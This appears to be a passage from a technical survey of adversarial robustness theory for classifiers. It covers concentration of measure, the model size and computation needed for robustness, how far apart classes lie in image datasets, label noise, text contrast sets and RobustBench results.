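"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained on 50 million examples and made no errors on 20 million more. A search that moved points along the inner sphere did find errors, on average only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Moving along the sphere never changes the true label, and an adversary who must stay on the two spheres cannot get from one to the other with a move shorter than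 0.3. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists against this adversary at every radius below 0.3.

The explanation is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines this with a function α(t), the largest probability that can lie more than t away from such a set. On high-dimensional spheres, α(t) falls exponentially as t grows.

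The squared coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions add up to 1, so a single coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. About 95% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction we call north. Only about 1.3% of the sphere is more than 0.1 from the northern hemisphere.

The same geometry applies to a small set of errors. For a given area, the set that lies farthest from the rest of the sphere on average is a cap around one pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere has to reach down to 0.10 above the equator, where most of the other points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order z/√d, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. Their approximation for the best case is z/√d itself:

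| Share of the inner sphere mislabelled | Best average distance, d = 500 | Best average distance, d = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.031 |

A classifier has to reduce its error rate by a factor of 10,000 to raise the average distance from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found average distances close to the largest possible for their error rates.

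The bound applies to every classifier that mislabels a positive fraction of the sphere, whatever learner produced it. It does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and a simple rule that thresholds the input's distance from the centre at 1.15 makes none here. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) makes this point in arguing that the task is hard only for particular network designs.

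A network that suited the task did find a perfect classifier. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 directions, and the network makes no errors when every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. It met this condition after training on 50 million examples. When it was trained on only one million, more than 300 coefficients fell outside the range, but it still made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical input mixes all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an adversary can pick a direction where they don't. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network as a perfect classifier and then trained it in the ordinary way. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors.

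Nearest neighbours do much worse on this task, despite their guarantee for separated data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that points on the outer sphere are usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other. In 500 dimensions, two random outer points are about 1.84 apart, while an outer and an inner point are about 1.64 apart. The learner therefore mislabels almost every outer point, and by a rough calculation it would need more than 10¹⁶⁰ examples before this changed. The same paper gives a spectral method that produces a robust classifier for this task.

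Concentration probably does not explain much about images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that covers about 1% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but lies an average of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network that mislabelled 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie much farther from typical inputs than they can on a sphere. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

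### How large a model has to be

A robust classifier may also be too complicated for a model of practical size. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies this for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. If the radius is less than a quarter of the gap, a network can be robustly correct on N separated training examples with d features using only about N × d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For new examples, the number of parameters needed may grow exponentially with d.

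The hard case is a grid in which each of the first d − 1 features takes one of five values, spaced 0.2 apart. The last feature is slightly above 1/2 if the label is 1 and slightly below 1/2 if the label is 0. Thresholding the last feature at 1/2 gives perfect standard accuracy, but an adversary can erase the tiny difference. A robust classifier therefore has to infer the label from the position in the grid, and the labels there follow no pattern. The classes are still at least 0.2 apart, so the nearest-class rule is robust at any radius below 0.1.

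The grid has 5¹⁰, or about ten million, positions with 11 features and about 10²¹ with 31. A type of model can produce every labelling of these positions only if its VC dimension is at least the number of positions. Allowing a small share of errors lowers this requirement only by a constant factor. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most polynomially with its number of parameters, so a network that is not exponentially large in the number of features has robust error above a fixed constant for some labelling.

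The result covers every learner that returns a model of moderate size, for any type of model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with the number of parameters. Nearest neighbours can avoid the limit by storing an exponentially large sample. But the labels in the example have no pattern, so by the no-free-lunch argument, a learner that has seen only half of the grid has an expected robust error of at least 1/4. The example therefore requires exponentially many samples as well as exponentially many parameters. The exponential size may be unnecessary if the labels follow some rule.

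Li and colleagues prove that if we assume only a gap between the classes, some separated classes need exponentially large networks even for perfect standard accuracy. The grid is a stronger example because one straight cut is enough for standard accuracy. Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional curved surface inside a space with many more dimensions, d. The required network size then grows exponentially with k instead of d, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. They cite an estimate that handwritten digits with 784 pixels have a k of only about ten.

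Two papers from 2025 reduce the network size needed to fit the training set robustly. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* shows that the network's layers can be narrow. *The Cost of Robustness* tightens the bounds on the number of parameters, partly by projecting N examples from d dimensions to m, where m grows only about as fast as log N. The projection never increases the distance between two points, so it doesn't enlarge an adversary's moves, and it keeps at least (5/12)√(m/d) of the gap between classes. If it reduces 3,072 features to 300, at least 13% of the gap remains. Neither result applies to robust error on new data.

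### When simple rules are not enough

The grid is an extreme case of a more general problem, in which a simple classifier can be accurate but every robust classifier is complicated. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives two examples.

In the first, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Let ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞. Among linear rules that add up some of the features and use the sign of the sum, a rule with more features is more accurate but less robust:

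| Features in the sum | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 22,500 | 99.87% | practically 0 |

Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust error above some constant, however many features there are. But if we first round each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1, we undo anything the adversary did. The sum of 22,500 rounded features has 99.87% accuracy on both measures. In this example, accuracy and robustness conflict only for learners restricted to linear classifiers. (The classes overlap slightly, because every combination of features can occur with either label, so the robust error is tiny but not zero.)

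The second example has separated classes but no such easy repair. The input contains a string of random bits z and one extra feature. The label is g(z), where g is extremely hard to compute, and the extra feature is ε times the label. A classifier can read the label from the extra feature with perfect standard accuracy, but an adversary can erase this feature. A robust classifier then has to compute g(z). This is possible for ε below 1/2, because rounding recovers the bits, but it takes time exponential in the number of bits. Any classifier that runs much faster has robust error close to 1/2.

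This limit applies to every learner that returns a fast classifier, even a learner that knows the distribution exactly. Nakkiran says that such a g is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that a function hard only for networks of the size in use is more realistic. He concludes that the trade-off seen in practice may come from the structure of current classifiers rather than the data.

### Computing time

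Finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists, is simple enough to use, and can be identified from a modest sample. Bubeck and colleagues show that a learner that knows N candidate classifiers, one of which is robust, needs only on the order of log N examples to find a robust one. With 2^d candidates, this is on the order of d examples, but checking every candidate takes time exponential in d.

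The paper then constructs a task where this wasted time seems unavoidable. In most directions, the inputs follow the same bell curve for both classes. In a hidden low-dimensional subspace, the two classes are well separated, but each matches a bell curve in its mean, its variance and many other averages. A simple linear classifier is accurate on this task but not robust, but a learner that found the hidden subspace could build a robust classifier.

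The proof covers learners that use the data only through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the distribution, with a small error. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, all work this way. Any such learner needs exponentially many queries in d to find a robust classifier for the hidden subspace, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

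Nearest neighbours do not use statistical queries, so the theorem does not cover them. Bubeck and colleagues expect them to need exponentially many examples too, because the distances from an input to the two classes have almost the same distribution. A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaces the restriction on queries with a standard cryptographic assumption. If the assumption is true, no efficient learner of any kind can solve the paper's new task, although a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations almost as large as the inputs.

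These results show that some tasks are hard, and recent work finds others where robustness costs almost no extra time. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, assume that the inputs follow a standard bell curve in d dimensions. They compare the learner with all classifiers for which the probability of an input within r of the boundary is at most K × r, for every r. For a tolerance τ, their algorithm returns a classifier whose standard error is at most τ above the lowest in this group. An adversary can change its label on at most a constant times Kε of the inputs. If Kε is at most of order τ, the running time is about

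d^(K²/τ²)

ignoring logarithms in the exponent. This matches a known lower bound for statistical-query learners that aim only for accuracy.

The older algorithm for accuracy fits a polynomial P to the labels and outputs 1 wherever P is positive. This boundary can be so wrinkled that a large share of inputs lie close to it. One could require P to vary little within each ε-ball, but computing the highest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues avoid this by adding one variable, a, which stands for a radius. They look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that rises with a at least as fast as it can change with x:

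‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

If this condition holds everywhere, moving x while raising a by the distance moved never lowers Q. So for every x′ within ε of x, Q(x′, 0) lies between Q(x, −ε) and Q(x, ε). The difference between these two values bounds how much Q(·, 0) can vary within ε of x, without a search for the worst point. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average, then smooths Q to make the bounds reliable.

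*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) had already given a robust algorithm for straight boundaries that matches the running time of the best non-robust one. The algorithm corrects isolated points whose label differs from that of most nearby points. It does not extend to more complicated boundaries, because it would also erase a narrow band whose correct label differs from that of its surroundings.

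For some groups of classifiers, learning takes impractically long with or without robustness. If the label-1 region may be any convex set, K can be of order d^(1/4), which puts √d in the exponent. The inputs also fill the whole space, leaving no gap between the classes, so the result doesn't cover the separated task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, where finding a robust classifier remains hard.

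## Whether real data are separated

Whether conflicting pairs limit a real classifier depends on how close together examples with different labels are. Researchers have found large gaps between such examples in image datasets, but the full distribution may contain closer pairs than the sample does. In text, changing one word can reverse the correct label, so conflicts are easy to find.

### Distances between images

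Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of ImageNet's photographs, sorted into nine broad classes). For each training image, and then for each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, with ε set to a typical radius for each dataset.

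| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is above 2ε, so none of these pairs conflict. The figures exclude a few training images. SVHN contains one image twice, labeled "1" in one copy and "5" in the other, and some very noisy images, at least one of them mislabeled. In Restricted ImageNet, three images are labeled both "cat" and "dog", and two others are very noisy.

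Leaving these images out greatly increases the smallest distance but barely changes the lowest robust error. At any radius, the duplicates force only one error in 73,257 training examples for SVHN and three in 257,748 for Restricted ImageNet, about 0.001% in both cases.

### What a sample can show

The smallest gap in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows, because new examples only add pairs. CIFAR-10's training set has about 1.1 billion pairs of images with different labels, whereas comparing the test images with the training images involves only 450 million. In all four datasets, the comparison with fewer pairs had the larger minimum. The smallest gap in the whole distribution could be much smaller, or zero.

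Classes can be well separated even when no classifier can predict them accurately. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again, to check that real classes are further apart than arbitrary groups of images. The real classes were further apart, but the random groups were also well separated in two of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both above the 0.062 needed. On MNIST, the two distances were 0.231 and 0.290, above the 0.2 needed there. When ten labels are assigned at random, no classifier can expect to be right about more than 10% of new images.

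Randomizing the labels on CIFAR-10 hardly changed the average distance to the nearest training image with a different label, which was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. Most of that distance therefore seems to come from how thinly 50,000 images are spread over 3,072 dimensions, rather than from differences between the classes.

Yang and colleagues argue that if close images with different labels exist, they are too rare to show up in the test sets, so a classifier could still be accurate and robust on those sets. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is within 2ε of a training image with a different label, so, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of new images would be. But this bound covers only conflicts with the 50,000 training images. A new image may also conflict with images that nobody has collected, and the bound is the same 0.03% when CIFAR-10 is randomly labelled.

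They also trained networks on the training and test images together, to check that a standard network can represent an accurate and robust classifier for these datasets. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test set, and the results on MNIST and SVHN were almost as high, so the network's design is not the obstacle on these images. This is little evidence that a network can be accurate and robust on new images, since a robust classifier also exists for the CIFAR-10 images with random labels.

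One reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that real-world classes are never well separated. Most images outside benchmarks are uncurated, with varied lighting and lenses, and other objects partly hide the one in the label. Varied lighting can make the images within a class more diverse without bringing them within a few hundredths of another class. Hidden objects are a more serious problem, because photographs of a cat and a dog may be almost identical if a blanket covers the whole animal. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors responded, but wrote that the response had resolved only some of the concerns. The paper also warns that curated benchmarks may give "a false sense of security".

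### The lowest robust error on real images

The smallest distance depends on a single pair of examples, so the lowest robust error is a better measure. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) calculated it for two classes at a time, with 2,000 training images from each. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the lowest robust error under ℓ∞ attacks is zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the benchmark radius of 8/255. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, it stays at zero until the radius is almost 0.5. At 0.5 an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the lowest robust error jumps to 1/2.

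Trained networks do much worse than this minimum. For ℓ2 perturbations, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the difference grew with the radius and was largest on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training stopped working beyond a radius of 1.5.

The difference is even larger with more classes. Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 radius where the lowest possible robust error is close to zero, the network's robust error was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for always answering "ship". Larger networks lowered the error slightly, and only at small radii.

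They also bounded the minimum for all ten classes, using the full training sets. The lower bound is zero for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2, four times the benchmark radius. The best network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness had an error of 0.8 at that radius, though such guarantees can overstate the true robust error. At a radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found about three million sets of three CIFAR-10 images, and ten million sets of four, whose balls overlap. Including these sets did not raise the lower bound above the one computed from conflicting pairs alone.

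All these minimums come from training images, so they have the same weakness as the distance measurements. The comparison with trained networks is still informative, because both papers tested the networks on the same images used to train them. A classifier with almost no robust errors exists for those images, so conflicting labels cannot explain why training did not find it.

### From training images to new ones

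At smaller radii, networks can fit the training images robustly but do badly on new ones. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031:

| Training method | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
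| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50 points lower on the test images than on the training images. Yang and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the trade-off comes from training methods that generalize poorly. They tried to reduce the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap by 16 points, but 12 came from lower accuracy on the training images and only 4 from higher accuracy on the test images.

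A large drop on new images does not rule out conflicts. A network that robustly memorized random labels would score 100% on its training images and 10% on new ones, and the distribution would be the cause. CIFAR-10's labels are not random, since ordinary networks predict nearly all of them. But labels could still become unpredictable close to many images, even though they are predictable at the images themselves.

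### Images that people disagree about

One way to look for such unpredictability is to ask people. A dataset called CIFAR-10H records how a number of people labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these answers to give each image a score:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any one other label)

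If everyone agrees with the official label, the score is 0. If 70% choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means another label is just as popular as the official one, and a score of 2 means everyone chose the same different label.

More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The average score is below 0.1. The share of people who disagree with an image's official label cannot exceed its score, so on average less than 10% of people disagree with the label.

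Networks tend to fail on the images that people find ambiguous. For the robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the images they mislabelled had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23. However, the most ambiguous images account for only a small part of the robust error. Zhang and Evans let a network with 59.5% robust accuracy abstain on the 2% of test images with uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every image removed. The removed images made up only about 4% of the network's original failures.

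An ambiguous image can lower robust accuracy more if many other images lie close to it. Zhang and Evans tried to estimate this effect with a version of the concentration argument used for the two spheres. They looked for a region that contains at least 8% of the images, has an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, and has as few images as possible within ε of it. If a classifier's mistakes filled this region, an adversary could cause an error on every image within ε of it. At the benchmark ℓ∞ radius, 18% of images were within ε of the best region they found, which suggests a limit of about 82% on robust accuracy. Without the condition on uncertainty, the limit was 90%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

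This limit is uncertain. The search was approximate, and a better one might find a region that leaves fewer images open to attack, which would raise the limit. The calculation also assumes a standard error of at least 8%, but the best robust network on the leaderboard now has one of 6.4%. Finally, the calculation takes a classifier's mistakes as given and estimates how far an adversary can exploit them, so it doesn't show that the mistakes were unavoidable.

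### Perturbed images that people misread

A more direct test is to show people the images an adversary has changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 74%. They asked people to label perturbed images that had fooled it, and estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of the whole perturbed test set. The rest no longer matched their original labels. The researchers also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and datasets grew.

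Some of these misread images may reveal real conflicts. If changing a photograph of a horse by 8/255 can produce an image that could pass for a genuine photograph of a deer, then the two images are within ε of each other. If people just can't tell what the changed image shows, there may be no genuine image of another class nearby, in which case a robust classifier could label the whole ball around the photograph "horse" without losing accuracy.

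The 90% figure also applies only to perturbations that the researchers chose to fool one network. Perturbations chosen to fool another network would be different, and people might misread more or fewer of them.

### Mislabelled training images

Wrong labels in the training set can make a classifier fragile even when the true classes are far apart. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true label is always 0, but a random 1% of the training labels are wrong. A learner fits every training label exactly and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its standard error is zero, because a new input almost never coincides with a mislabelled one. But an adversary with ε = 0.001 can succeed on any input within 0.001 of a mislabelled point:

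| Training examples | Mislabelled examples | Expected robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 86% |

More data makes this classifier less robust because the learner fits labels it should have ignored. The distribution does not cause this, since the classifier "always 0" has no errors of either kind.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a general version for two classes. Suppose that it takes N balls of radius ε/2 to cover all the possible inputs, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. With at least

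(8N/η) × ln(2N/δ)

training examples, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least 1/4, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof finds a set of balls that hold a large share of the data and are each likely to receive a mislabelled example. Any input in such a ball is then within ε of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

N can be enormous for images. To cover every possible MNIST image at ε = 0.2, N must be a number more than 500 digits long, whereas in experiments wrong labels already reduce robustness with 50,000 images. The theorem therefore can't explain what happens in practice. No one can lower the required sample size much without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal give distributions where some classifier fits an exponentially large noisy sample and is still robust. That classifier outputs the wrong label only at the mislabelled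 points, which are so far apart that few new inputs come near them.

They suggest that neural networks do more damage because they cannot make such tiny exceptions. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in the plane. The classifier fits a mislabelled point by assigning its wrong label to a T-shaped region, which is very narrow on the line but wide just above it. A small upward push can then move inputs into this region even if they are far along the line from the mislabelled point.

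The kind of labelling error also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 in which each label was the majority vote of three people and about 9% of the labels were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few other images near them for an adversary to exploit. Random errors also affect typical images, which have many neighbours.

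With CIFAR-10's original labels, only about 2% of test images have an uncertainty above 0.7, yet the ordinary network trained by Yang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of zero. Labelling errors therefore probably explain little of the fragility seen on CIFAR-10.

### Text

For text, one can measure distance by the number of words an adversary must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. "The food was good" and "The food was not good" are at distance 1 and express opposite opinions, so they conflict even at the smallest possible radius.

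Such conflicts may be even harder to see in a sample of text than in a sample of images. Two film reviews in a dataset usually differ in almost every word, so the dataset looks widely separated. But a person can often reverse a review's verdict with a few changes. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020), experts made small changes to test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. Language models did worse on these "contrast sets" than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. The models were often too stable, keeping their old answer when they should have changed it.

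Requests to chatbots can conflict in the same way. "How do I get into my email account?" is harmless, but replacing "my" with "her" may turn it into a request to break into someone else's account. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, many of which share words with dangerous requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that responds the same way to prompts that differ by only a word or two will either refuse many safe prompts or comply with many unsafe ones.

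Two similar texts with different correct labels force little robust error if one of them is rare, as an altered review may be. Short requests are more likely to be a problem because people do send both versions.

The usual remedy is to restrict the adversary to changes that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym. This removes many of the conflicts, but someone then has to decide which changes preserve the meaning, and two words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be synonyms in another.

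### How much of the current gap conflicts can explain

In 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust image classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column of the table below gives the average loss of standard accuracy relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy, robust models | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Loss against similar design |
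| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

These are averages over models published since about 2018, so they understate what the best models can do. The leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 still fails on 24.7% of images under attack. How many of these failures could come from conflicting labels?

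The unavoidable robust error cannot be higher than the error of any classifier already trained. If the leaderboard's attacks find nearly all the failures, conflicts and random labels together account for at most about 25 percentage points of error. This upper limit has fallen quickly. In 2020, the TRADES network trained by Yang and colleagues had 46% robust accuracy against the stronger of their two attacks, so the data could have accounted for as many as 54 points, at least 29 of which have since proved avoidable.

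Random labels account for very little of the remaining error. The best ordinary model correctly predicts 99.5% of CIFAR-10's test labels, so at most about half a percentage point can come from labels that the image does not determine. That estimate may be slightly too low, since researchers have for years chosen models by their scores on this same test set.

That leaves about 24 points to divide between conflicts that an adversary can exploit and failures of training. The sample measurements found almost no conflicts, but they would have missed many kinds. The human study suggests that up to about 10 points could come from perturbed images that no longer match their labels. If that figure is right, better training could recover roughly 15 points. Conflicts could well account for fewer than 10 points, because a classifier may be able to use differences between images that people miss, and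 some misread images have no genuine neighbour from another class.

The loss of standard accuracy is harder to explain by conflicts. In a finite set of images, only pairs within ε of each other can force such a loss, and the closest pair with different labels in CIFAR-10's training set is almost seven times that far apart. A distribution like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed could still force a loss even if the sample contained no close pairs. But Bunzel found one robust model on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and one on ImageNet that were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. This is only weak evidence that the loss is avoidable, because the ordinary networks used older training recipes or, in some cases, a slightly different design.

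CIFAR-100 and ImageNet leave more room for conflicts. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and in the data that Paleka and Sanyal used, the majority vote of three people was wrong for about 40% of its images, compared with 9% for CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so its larger losses could equally come from a lack of data. For ImageNet, the separation that Yang and colleagues measured applies to nine broad classes at a radius of 0.005. The leaderboard uses 1,000 classes and a radius about three times as large, and it gives different labels to many pairs of similar photographs that shared a label in the nine-class version.
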